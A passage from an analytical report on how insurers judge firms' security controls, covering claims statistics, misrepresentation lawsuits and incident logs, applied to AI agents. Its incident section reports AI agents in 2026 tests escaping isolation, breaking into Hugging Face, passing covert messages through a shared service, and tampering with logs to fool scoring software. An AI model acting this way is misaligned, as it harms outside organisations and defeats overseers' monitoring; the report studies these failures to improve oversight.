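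MFA illustrates this conclusion. A Microsoft study found that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by 99%, yet it had the lowest score of the eleven controls in Marsh McLennan's study of whole organizations. Woods and Seymour suggest that MFA is less effective when a firm rolls it out inconsistently. They add that the difference between the studies could also arise because Marsh's clients face more capable attackers than the average account holder, or because Marsh's study did not allow for other differences between firms.

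The evidence on backups bears more directly on the difference between having a control and having one that works. In a study of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment, firms with backups were no less likely to pay than firms without them. But firms that could recover their data paid in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for the rest. Woods and Seymour call this result somewhat tautological, since a firm that can recover has less reason to pay. Even so, asking "Do you keep backups?" on an insurance form would not have separated the firms that paid from those that didn't.

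One of the review's main sources is Coalition, a cyber insurer with which both Woods and Seymour are affiliated. The review reports that in Coalition's 2023 figures, policyholders with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. Those using software that its maker no longer updates were 3.69 times as likely, and those with exposed devices from Fortinet, a maker of remote-access equipment, were three times as likely. An insurer can find many such weaknesses by scanning a client's systems from outside, without relying on the client to describe them accurately.

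Claims can be rare even when one group's rate is several times another's. Another insurer, At-Bay, reports a claims frequency of 0.19% for firms that run Microsoft's email server themselves and 0.07% for firms that use Google's cloud email. The first rate is nearly three times the second, but the difference is only 12 claims per 10,000 firms.

Woods and Seymour also conclude that rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, which goes further than the evidence. The studies mostly compared firms that had chosen different controls, so they don't show what happens when an insurer requires a control that a firm wouldn't have chosen. Marsh McLennan's strongest result, on hardening, also came from a yes-or-no question, but it named a specific automatic mechanism. An AI insurance form could do the same by asking whether software blocks refunds above a daily total. A "yes" to that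 question would be more informative than a "yes" to "Does a person oversee the agent?"

### Careful firms, false answers and missing applicants

A useless control can score well if careful firms are more likely to have it. In another invented example, 500 careful firms each have a 2% chance of a claim and 500 careless firms each have a 6% chance. The control does nothing, but 90% of the careful firms and 50% of the careless ones have it. Claims come from 24 of the 700 firms that answer yes (3.4%) and 16 of the 300 that answer no (5.3%). The control scores about 1.6, which is higher than MFA scored with all three answers combined.

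The real data contain signs of this problem. Marsh found that firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event, although a rehearsal mainly prepares a firm for what happens after an attacker gets in. Marsh's explanation is that exercises lead firms to improve their other controls. This is plausible, but well-run firms may also do more of everything. Woods and Seymour give a similar example from the ransomware study, in which 69% of victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA has no obvious effect on a firm's ability to rebuild its systems, so they suspect that firms with MFA also tend to have better security overall.

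Differences between firms can also hide a control's real benefit. Banks and other financial firms invest in the best controls but suffer many attacks because criminals target them. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* uses a causal model of cyber risk to show how simple comparisons between security and harm can produce spurious results. An analyst can compare firms of similar size in the same industry, but the 2023 study considered each control without accounting for the firm's other controls.

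False answers usually make a useful control look less effective than it is. Suppose a control reduces the chance of a claim from 8% to 2%, a true ratio of 4. Of 1,000 firms, 600 have the control and 400 don't, but half of those without it say they do. The 800 firms that answer yes then include 200 that lack the control, and together they have 28 claims, a rate of 3.5%. The 200 firms that answer no still have a rate of 8%, so the measured ratio is about 2.3 instead of 4.

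Firms have a reason to answer yes, because Marsh designed the self-assessment to also serve as an insurance application that several insurers accept. Herzenstein argues that MFA scores low because nearly every applicant reports having it. The ratio compares claim rates instead of numbers of firms, so this alone would make it less reliable but would not lower it, though false answers would.

A ratio of 2 could therefore come from an effective control that many firms falsely declare or from a useless control that careful firms tend to adopt. The difference may not matter much for setting premiums. But if the insurer makes the control a condition of cover, careless firms will start to answer yes too, and the past ratio will no longer predict future claims well.

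The claims data also leave out many firms with poor security, because insurers turn them away. In a 2024 survey, 69% of insurers, agents and brokers knew of applicants that could not get cyber cover because they lacked minimum security practices (Claims Journal, *Insurance Industry Contributing to Improved Cyber Hygiene in the U.S., Survey Shows*, 2024). Firms that insurers accept without MFA may have unusual strengths elsewhere, which would make MFA look less useful than it is. The error is worse if a study counts rejected applicants as firms with no claims, since a firm without a policy cannot make a claim.

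Small firms are also scarce in the data. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that large corporations with mature security programs dominate the market, while some estimates put the share of small and medium-sized businesses with cyber insurance at about 20%. The retailer's team of clerks may have little in common with the firms that most of these ratios are based on.

Finally, the companies that publish the figures have something to sell. Marsh earns money from advising on and placing insurance, and Stransky said the 2023 study helped its clients justify spending more on MFA. Woods and Seymour note that the industry studies weren't conventionally peer reviewed and often left out details of their methods. Even so, the results don't look like advertising, because the measures that came out strongest are mostly routine maintenance, which is hard to sell as a product. Marsh McLennan's low score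 for MFA also contradicted most insurers' advice at the time.

### What firms changed to get cover

There is better evidence that insurers' requirements changed what firms do. *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool* (FIR Risk Advisory, 2025) cites a 2025 white paper on health care from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that 80% of survey respondents had added controls, staff or audits specifically to qualify for cover. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that 76% of surveyed companies increased their security investment to apply for cover.

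These large shares are evidence that insurance requirements produce more than signed forms, since a new employee or an audit costs money. But "controls, staff or audits" covers very different changes. The 80% would include both a hospital that hired somebody to read its logs and one that switched on a setting nobody maintains. The answers are also self-reported, and some respondents would probably have made the same changes without insurance.

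Adoption rates rose in Marsh McLennan's data as well. Risk & Insurance reports that between 2023 and 2025 the share of organizations with EDR grew from 82% to 91%, and the share that test email attachments in isolation before delivery grew from 75% to 83%. The largest increase was in the share with a target window for installing urgent updates, which reached 89% in 2025. Risk & Insurance gives the 2023 figure as 53%, while Herzenstein gives 24%. The figures probably differ because the earlier study had separate questions about critical vulnerabilities and the slightly less dangerous "high severity" ones.

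Changing a target in a policy document takes only a moment, but installing every update within a week requires staff, testing and interruptions to other work. The jump to 89% could mean that firms patch much faster, write more ambitious policies, or both. Herzenstein also reports that the share of organizations managing administrator rights on staff computers through dedicated software fell from 35% to 27%. This control had the second-highest score in 2023, and he takes the decline as a sign that it is much harder to implement than switching on MFA for cloud software.

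Firms don't always use the help that comes with a policy, either. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry think tank that published Pain and Romanosky's report, found that 32.5% of survey respondents didn't know about free risk services included in their policies. It also says insurers still struggle to tell clients apart by risk, so the terms they offer give only weak incentives to improve.

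Even a control that firms adopt properly can become less effective as attackers respond to it. According to Insurance Portal, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re wrote in 2024 that cyber claims data showed attackers turning to ways around multi-factor authentication (MFA). Gallagher Re still considers simple MFA better than none, but advises insurers to ask how a firm applies it.

We can't tell from total claims whether wider adoption of controls has worked. Herzenstein cites figures from the insurer Chubb showing that claims frequency for large US companies fell by 34% in 2025, while the average claim at the largest firms doubled. He points out that better controls might have prevented the routine losses, but Chubb might also have changed which clients it accepted or how much of each loss they pay themselves.

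### What carries over to AI agents

A study of AI claims that relied on yes-or-no answers would have almost the same statistical problems as the cyber studies, however many claims it covered. If nearly every applicant says that a person approves risky actions, the answer won't help an insurer choose between them. Firms that supervise their agents carefully will also tend to do other things well, and firms like the retailer will count as having human approval.

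The sizes of the ratios don't carry over to AI agents, because MFA and hardening work mainly against intruders, while an agent can lose money with no attacker present. The hardening result may be a reasonable analogy for limits on an agent's tools and transactions, since software enforces both. A firm can set a daily refund cap without a study to confirm that analogy, but an insurer shouldn't assume that the cap will reduce claims by a factor of 5.58.

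Human approval has no close counterpart among the cyber controls, but log reading has one in the security operations center, a team that watches a firm's systems for signs of attack. In 2023, having a center with basic alerts scored 2.19. A further question about round-the-clock staffing, containing attacks and constant improvement scored only 1.56, which does not fit well with the idea that a control's quality matters more than its presence. In the 2025 update, however, round-the-clock monitoring and continuous improvement strengthened the signal, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). The evidence somewhat supports having people watch for alerts, but it is less clear how much each improvement adds.

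AI insurers also have few claims to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 500 firms that use agents, and ten make a claim in a year. If 50 firms said they had no approval step, and approval halves the risk, the insurer should expect about two claims from those 50 and eight from the rest. By chance, the 50 could easily have no claims, which would make approval look useless, or four, which would make it look far more effective than it is. The insurer could learn faster from smaller mistakes. A refund agent makes thousands of decisions a month, so the insurer could check a sample of past refunds to see how many bad ones got through, without waiting for enough claims to compare.

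## Signed statements that did not match practice: court cases and audit failures

A few lawsuits and settlements describe what a firm signed and what someone later said was true, but claims data can't show how many firms sign false answers. These cases concern ordinary computer security, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy, and most rest on allegations that no court tested.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

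International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. It had suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020, when hackers logged in with an administrator's username and password. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), ICS told Travelers about that attack when it applied and said it had since improved its security.

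ICS submitted an application and a separate attestation about MFA. Its president (the chief executive in some accounts) signed both. On the application, ICS answered yes when asked whether it required MFA for "administrative or privileged access". According to JD Supra, the attestation covered web-based email, remote access, and administrator access to directory services, backups, network equipment, staff computers and servers.

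The policy took effect on April 4 with a limit of $1 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). In May, attackers got into an ICS server and installed ransomware. Travelers investigated the claim and said that ICS used MFA only on its firewall. Travelers refunded the premium and on July 6 asked a federal court to rescind the policy.

Under Illinois law, an insurer can void a policy if a false answer was meant to deceive or materially affected the insurer's acceptance of the risk, so Travelers did not necessarily have to prove that anyone had lied. Travelers said it would have refused to insure ICS had it known the truth. The insurance broker Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application* explains that the misstatement has to matter to the risk the policy covers, but not necessarily to the particular loss.

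ICS had arguments available. *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, by the law firm Taft, points out that the question on the application didn't mention servers. The attestation did, but it didn't specify what kind of MFA. An administrator who needs a badge to enter the server room and a password to log in has given two proofs of identity. The signature blocks also asked the signer to certify the answers only to the best of his knowledge and belief. Taft argues that under a 2003 Illinois decision, this wording would have required Travelers to prove that the signer knew or believed the answers were false.

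No court ruled on any of these points. On August 26, seven weeks after Travelers sued, Travelers and ICS jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, and the court entered the order four days later. ICS may have agreed because the allegations were true, or because fighting over a $1 million policy would have cost too much. Bortnick and Meer report in *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers, Carriers* that the parties stipulated only that Travelers "asserted" it had relied on incorrect statements. The case shows that an insurer can obtain rescission over an MFA attestation, but it does not show how a judge would interpret one.

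### Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health

Cottage Health System runs hospitals in southern California. According to a class action by its patients, the records of about 32,500 of them were open to anyone on the internet for about eight weeks in late 2013. Cottage's insurer, Columbia Casualty Company, later sued to recover what it had paid. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) compares Cottage's answers on a "Risk Control Self Assessment" with what Columbia says it found.

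| What Cottage answered | What Columbia alleges |
|---|---|
| It checks for security patches weekly and installs them within 30 days | Some software was so old that patches no longer existed |
| It replaces factory default settings | Default settings had allowed anonymous access since the server's operating system was installed |
| It reassesses threats at least once a year | It did no regular risk assessments and reviewed its policies every three years |
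| It can detect unauthorized access | It had no vulnerability scanner |
| It audits outside firms that hold sensitive data every year, and requires them to have enough assets or insurance | The vendor involved had neither, and Cottage produced no evidence of any audit |

These are one side's claims, and some are stronger than others. A vulnerability scanner looks for weaknesses rather than intruders, so a hospital without one could still have a way to detect unauthorized access. The allegation about default settings is much more direct, because Columbia says those settings caused the breach.

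Besides rescission, Columbia relied on a policy exclusion for any loss connected with a failure to "continuously implement" the controls described in the application. A separate condition required Cottage to maintain those controls. An insurer that uses such an exclusion only has to show that the control was missing later, not that the answer was false when the client signed it.

The exclusion did not apply if an employee got around a control negligently, or deliberately but without the hospital's permission. Under similar wording, the online retailer could argue that its clerk's careless approvals fell under the exception for negligence. It could also argue that it had never stopped implementing the control, since a person answered every prompt.

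Another exception protected a client that replaced a control with one "at least as effective". A firm that switched from human approval to an automated classifier might need this exception, and would have to know the catch rates of both to use it.

Columbia funded a $4.125 million settlement with the patients and spent more than $1 million on legal defense and breach response, while reserving the right to reclaim all of it. A federal court dismissed its first suit in July 2015. Mintz's *Federal Court Dismisses (Without Prejudice) CNA's Cyber Insurance Lawsuit* (2015) explains that the policy required the two sides to try to resolve the dispute out of court first. Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in May 2016.

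The second suit then stalled behind a parallel case in state court, and Columbia appealed against the delay (Sistrunk, 2017, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*). In October 2017, nearly four years after the breach, a state judge ruled that Cottage could proceed against another insurer, which had sold it cover for losses above Columbia's limit (Sistrunk, 2017, *Excess Insurer Must Face $4M Data Breach Coverage Suit*). An insurer that plans to check controls by disputing claims should expect some disputes to take this long.

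### How courts treat an answer that is partly true

A property insurance ruling suggests how a judge might treat a control that covers only part of a firm. In the case, described in Carlton Fields' *New York Federal Court Enforces Exclusion Barring Coverage for Claims*, the owners had stated that they rented out none of their properties short-term. They argued that this was "reasonably accurate" because they rented out only a few that way. The court called the answer "100% false". By the same reasoning, the statement "a person approves every refund above $200" would be false if refunds requested by email skipped the approval prompt, even if only 2% of refunds were requested by email.

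An insurer might also lose the right to rescind a policy if it knew at renewal about liabilities the policyholder failed to disclose. In a 2025 Illinois case, Call One did not mention a city audit when it renewed its policy, and the court found grounds for rescission. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations in Renewal* (2025) reports that Call One could not show that the insurer had waived its rights, because the insurer had not known about the liabilities at renewal and acted promptly once it learned of them.

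Insurers don't always win. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to rescind a property owner's policies after finding no misrepresentation in the application, according to Mealey's *Insurer's Rescission Bid Denied In Coverage Dispute As To Underlying Litigation* (2026).

### False statements to the US government

Like insurers with their clients, the US government relies on its contractors to report their own security accurately. Defense contractors that handle sensitive information must follow the 110 security controls in NIST SP 800-171. They score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and post the result in a government database. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment.

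LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors finished their own review in February 2024 and scored it −170. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144, according to the Department of Justice announcement *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*, which adds that the claims are allegations only.

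The government alleges that LOGZONE lacked required controls from May 2021, five months before it reported the perfect score, until March 2025, a year after the assessors had finished. If so, the outside assessment revealed the problem but did not lead to a prompt fix. Some controls could also have lapsed in the more than two years between the two scores.

In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell Aerospace, reached in August, the government contends that the company billed for work from 2020 to 2023 while two of its networks failed to meet the standard. Honeywell agreed to pay about $2.04 million, including $972,628 in restitution, and admitted no liability. The case did not depend on a signed score. Under the government's theory, a contractor can make a false claim by sending an invoice while it knows that a required control is missing.

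Other settlements follow the same pattern:

- Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, agreed to pay $8.4 million over alleged conduct between 2015 and 2021. KMAJ's *Raytheon, Nightwing to Pay $8.4M Cybersecurity Settlement* says the missing controls concerned an internal development system used for 29 defense contracts.
- Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, and the private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners agreed to pay $1.75 million. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* reports that they received credit for disclosing the problem themselves.
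- Illumina, a biotechnology company, settled a whistleblower's complaint about the security of genetic sequencing systems that it had sold to government agencies.

The government has two advantages over an insurer. It can make a contractor pay before anything goes wrong, because the Justice Department's position, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, is that a contractor can be liable without a data breach. It can also collect more than restitution, as it did from Honeywell, which paid about 2.1 times the restitution amount. An insurer that discovers a false answer before a loss can do little more than withdraw a discount or the coverage itself.

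The government also pays people who report false claims. Nixon Peabody's *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps* (2026) reports that the Honeywell case began with a suit by a former employee, who will receive $375,823. A retailer's support clerk who knows that nobody reads the complaints would usually have no comparable reason to tell the retailer's insurer.

### When outside audits are missing

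The Pentagon planned to reduce its reliance on self-assessment by requiring certification from outside assessors for many contracts that involve sensitive information, starting November 10, 2026. On July 13 it suspended the plan indefinitely. Nixon Peabody says the requirement would have applied to more than 100,000 businesses, and that the Pentagon presented the suspension as a way to lower barriers for small and medium-sized firms. Contractors must still follow the standard, but most will continue to assess their own compliance. An insurer faces much the same choice when it decides whether a $20,000 assessment is worthwhile for a small client, and most insurers have less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

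Cottage had said that it audited its vendors every year, but according to Columbia it failed or refused to produce evidence of any audit of the vendor involved in the breach. A retailer that buys its refund agent from another company could make a similar claim about that vendor with no evidence except the vendor's own certificate, such as one for AIUC-1.

An audit that takes place can still miss the problem, but court cases and settlements are a poor way to find out how often. The payment card investigations nearly always faulted the merchant, but investigators who know that a theft occurred will probably find a broken rule at most companies, so even these findings don't show whether earlier assessments had missed real faults.

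### How a signed statement goes wrong

Partial deployment is the clearest pattern in these cases. If Travelers was right, ICS used MFA in only one place but attested to using it almost everywhere. The person answering may know that the firm bought the product but not where it is switched on. Insurers can reduce this error by asking for a list of covered systems or a percentage instead of a yes. For an AI agent, they could ask which actions it can take without an approval prompt.

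A statement can also be true when the firm signs it and false later. Cottage's application required Cottage to report material changes until the policy was issued. After that, the "continuously implement" exclusion applied, so a client whose controls lapsed in the policy's third month could lose cover for a related loss even if it had met the reporting requirement. AI agents make this more likely because a vendor can change a default setting with an update, as Anthropic did with approval prompts.

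Some signers don't know whether their answers are true. Bortnick and Meer write that an average chief executive may lack the skills to understand a cyber application fully and may rely on technical staff for the answers. They report a growing consensus that a firm's technology or security chief should supply the information. This would help more with MFA than with human approval, because the security chief may know that the approval prompt exists but not what the support clerks do when it appears.

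A firm may honestly answer yes to an ambiguous question that its insurer understands differently. Taft's example of the badge and password shows how this could happen with MFA, and "human approval" has a much less settled meaning. It could mean that a person approves each action, approves a batch at the end of the day, or approved the agent's rules six months ago.

None of these cases established deceit, which is the hardest cause to prove. LOGZONE's two scores were 280 points apart, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, but LOGZONE settled without any finding of liability. Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove that a contractor meant to lie. Columbia likewise alleged that Cottage made its misstatements "negligently or with intent to deceive", so Columbia could prove either.

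In all of these disputes, the insurer or the government said that required controls were missing. The retailer has an approval step, but it is ineffective, so Travelers' and the government's arguments would be hard to apply to it. Lawsuits may discourage firms from declaring controls they don't have, but they give firms little reason to make sure their existing controls work.

### What rescission deters and whom it leaves unpaid

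A firm that knows its insurer may rescind the policy has a reason to check its answers on the application, especially if an honest mistake is enough. If insurers could rescind only for deliberate lies, an officer would be safer not asking how the approval step works in practice. Bortnick and Meer advise applicants to have evidence ready for each control they declare.

But rescission is a weak punishment for a firm that lies deliberately. Suppose an insurer refuses any applicant without MFA. A firm without it that tells the truth gets no cover, while one that lies is covered unless the insurer finds out. If the insurer does find out, it voids the policy and refunds the premium. Apart from legal costs and a damaged reputation, the firm ends up about where it would have been if it had told the truth. A firm that could have installed MFA in a month and bought valid cover loses much more, because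 it gave up that cover for a policy that turned out to be worthless.

A firm that makes an honest mistake on its application can lose as much as one that lies. *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage Because of Purported Misstatements*, an Inside Privacy article written by lawyers for policyholders, warns of "post-loss underwriting", in which an insurer waits for a claim and then searches the application for errors, including innocent ones unrelated to the loss. The article suggests limiting rescission to intentional misstatements of material facts. This would protect honest firms, but it would also protect officers who avoid checking whether their statements are true. Excluding only losses connected with the missing control is a middle course, since the rest of the policy stays in force.

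Rescission also affects people who never saw the application. According to Insurance Journal, the agreement that ended the ICS case left nobody with cover under the policy, regardless of when their claim arose. If the attack had cost an ICS customer money, the customer could have sued ICS, but ICS would have had no insurance to pay a judgment.

Cottage's patients were luckier because Columbia funded their $4.125 million settlement before suing Cottage to recover the money. The class had about 51,000 members, so the settlement came to roughly $81 each before lawyers' fees and expenses. If Columbia had refused at the start, the patients would have depended on what Cottage itself could pay, since the vendor had neither the cash nor the insurance to contribute.

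The same difference would matter for AI agents. The $140,000 refund loss is the retailer's own, so rescission would leave no one else uncompensated. If its agent instead sent thousands of customers' addresses to a stranger, the customers would bear part of the cost of a false answer about human approval. Insurance is least able to protect them when the firm is small and has few other assets, and insurers are also least likely to check a small firm's answers before issuing the policy.

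### Why court cases can't show how common the gap is

A false answer in a cyber application becomes a public lawsuit only if the firm has a loss and makes a claim, the insurer investigates and finds the discrepancy, and the two sides fail to settle privately. Lockton says it has increasingly seen insurers cite incorrect answers when they respond to claims, but it gives no figures.

A single court case doesn't show how common false answers are. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, and 1% of them make a claim each year. If 2,000 policyholders (20%) gave a false answer, about 20 of them will make a claim in a year. The insurer might discover five of those false answers and go to court over one. If only 200 (2%) gave a false answer, about two will make a claim, and a more thorough insurer might discover both and also go to court over one.

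Government settlements have a similar problem, though they don't depend on a loss. Hogan Lovells counts seven cybersecurity settlements in 2025 and says the Justice Department relies mainly on whistleblowers' suits. The number of settlements depends on how many employees know about a gap, are willing to report it and persuade the government to act. The LOGZONE case came from the government's own assessment rather than a whistleblower, according to The National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The Pentagon could estimate how often and by how much contractors' self-reported scores differ from assessors' scores if it assessed a random sample of contractors and published both sets of scores. An insurer could do the same with its own clients.

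## Logs that were kept but not read: incident reports

Keeping a log, as the retailer did, prevents nothing unless somebody notices what it records and acts. In 2026, several companies published accounts of AI agents that broke into systems without permission. The most detailed accounts give the dates of the early warnings and describe what people did about them. These accounts are direct evidence about agents, but most come from AI developers testing their own models rather than from businesses like the retailer, and none shows that insurance had an effect.

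### From a record to a smaller loss

To limit a loss, a log has to record the harmful event and the record has to stay intact. Then an alert or a reader has to pick it up, and someone has to act in time. Suppose a firm's log records 95% of its agent's harmful actions, and 60% of those records stay complete and available. An alert or a reader picks up 30% of what remains, and 80% of those cases lead to action in time. With these invented rates, the share of harmful actions that the log helps to limit is

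0.95 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. If the firm recorded everything and never lost a record, the share would rise only to 24%. If it left recording and storage alone and picked up 60% of the surviving records instead of 30%, the share would reach 27%. Yet the screenshots and sample entries that AIUC-1 auditors accept mostly concern recording and storage.

The retailer lost $140,000 over six weeks, or about $3,300 a day if the fraud ran at a steady pace. A supervisor who checked a sample of refunds every week and stopped the fraud on the eighth day would have limited the loss to about $27,000. One who checked monthly and stopped it on the thirtieth day would have limited it to $100,000.

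### What a log is worth after the loss

If a log is needed only to help reconstruct what happened, recording and storing it is enough. With the same invented rates, the firm could reconstruct 57% of the harmful actions, four times as many as it could limit.

An insurer can use such a log to establish how large the loss was, whether the agent exceeded its authorized scope (which may decide whether the policy pays), and whether a software vendor should bear part of the cost. The log can also help it price the next policy. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. The retailer would struggle to produce a complete report because the log for the first twelve days, which covers about $40,000 of the refunds, has expired.

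These uses also give an insurer a reason to ask for logs without asking who reads them. A log that nobody opened before the claim did nothing to prevent the loss, but it still helps the insurer handle the claim.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person harmed by an agent may depend on logs held by the company that provides the agent, which is also the company facing the claim. It proposes that the agent's software send the user a signed fingerprint of the log after every recorded action. If the provider later changes a record, the fingerprint no longer matches. A provider that supplies an altered log, or none within three days, loses the claim automatically. The design protects records only after the software has made them, and it assumes that the software records the agent's actions truthfully.

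### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off when agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report OpenAI published in August lists several earlier warnings.

| Date | What people or software noticed | What followed |
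|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared service as a message board, and unauthorized internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
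| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after the shared service failed | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control, then shut down and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, two weeks after the June alert. In June and early July, the monitoring worked and people investigated. The June responders had worked out that agents were using the service as a message board, but that information did not reach the leaders responsible for the response. On July 5, the message board's existence was not apparent to them.

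OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so tracing the alert to a test probably seemed to the responders to settle the matter. But it explained only where the activity came from, not whether it was safe.

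OpenAI also had software that scans its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The software covered many training runs and most of the company's own use of coding agents, but not these tests. As with partial MFA, OpenAI could truthfully have answered yes to a question on a form about whether it monitored its agents.

The agents also threatened the integrity of the records. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the software that scored the test. Hua and colleagues report that the investigators found agents had altered the output of their software tools in about 7% of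 the transcripts reviewed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring systems read. These findings are compatible, because a log that has not been tampered with can still accurately record a false result.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew about it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security telemetry, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' first action to July 9 and their last to 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted confidential data at 04:38 UTC on July 11, more than 57 hours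 before that last action.

The attack spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this did not reliably happen before. Hugging Face does not say in its disclosure when the first signal appeared or how long it took someone to look at it.

Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved only on July 20, nine days after they first extracted data. It had many records on its own servers, including 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages and that responders disabled on July 20.

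The logs were more useful after the attack. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what it says would usually take days. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later timeline, which describes about 17,600 actions that the company reconstructed from the attacking agent's own logs. The analysis also limited further harm by showing which passwords and keys the attacking agent had touched and Hugging Face needed to replace.

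### Longer delays and outside discovery

Other agent incidents took longer to come to light. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organizations during evaluations since April. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret because it may have found the breaches well before disclosing them. Neither delay shows whether anyone had looked at the logs in the meantime.

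The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies.

In ordinary computer security, outsiders often discover a breach first. The security firm Mandiant reported in 2025 that 57% of the organizations whose breaches it investigated in 2024 first learned of them from someone else, including attackers who sent a ransom note. Intruders had typically been inside for 10 days when the organization found them itself, compared with 26 days when an outside party other than the attacker reported the breach. These organizations had all suffered breaches serious enough to investigate, so they may not be typical.

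The comparison with the retailer is probably too generous. A bank or the police may warn a firm about stolen data, but the outsiders who know about the refund fraud are the customers who profit from it. If the retailer doesn't read its own log, it may not learn of the fraud until someone notices money missing from the accounts.

### Target, 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that Target's security software had raised alerts by November 30, and that a monitoring team in India had passed a warning to the security staff in Minneapolis. Target did not remove the malicious software until December 15, three days after the US Department of Justice contacted the company.

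Target later said its staff had evaluated a small amount of the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. As with OpenAI's June alert, people had looked at the warning and misjudged it. Target had also passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard that September. The breach cost about $290 million, according to Target's annual reports, and insurers paid $90 million of that. The insurers had a strong interest in whether anyone would act on an alert, but they could not learn that from a certificate.

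### Why review lapses

The simplest reason logs go unread is their volume. If the retailer's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to judge each one, a single day's log would take 33 hours to read. Reading fifty random entries would take less than an hour, but the retailer would have to pay for that hour every day, and on most days the reviewer would find no problems. A manager looking for savings could cut the review without any visible effect for months.

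Alerts are meant to solve this problem by drawing attention to the few entries that matter, but most are false, which creates another form of approval fatigue. Rapid7, which sells security monitoring, cites a 2025 survey by the training organization SANS in which 73% of organizations named false positives as their top challenge in detecting attacks.

Often nobody is assigned to read the log. At the retailer, neither the support team nor the chief operating officer ever thought checking it was their job. An article published by SANS about the Hugging Face attack recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that someone be authorized in advance to shut it down. That authority matters as much as having a named owner. Stopping an agent is certain to disrupt work immediately, while the harm it might do is uncertain, so a junior employee who has to ask permission will be tempted to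 wait.

Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff responding to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before, staff apparently needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the whole process should take about an hour. In the Hugging Face attack, a one-hour response would have finished with more than 56 of the 57 hours remaining. But the rule helps only if someone classifies the alert as severe, and the June alert might not have qualified.

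Agents may also work too fast for any human to read their logs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that when many agents are used together, human oversight may become overloaded before anyone can intervene.

### Automated review

Software could read the log instead. It can run on weekends, costs little per entry and doesn't become less attentive when the entries are repetitive. At Hugging Face, AI-assisted monitoring found an attack that human staff might well have missed among the daily noise.

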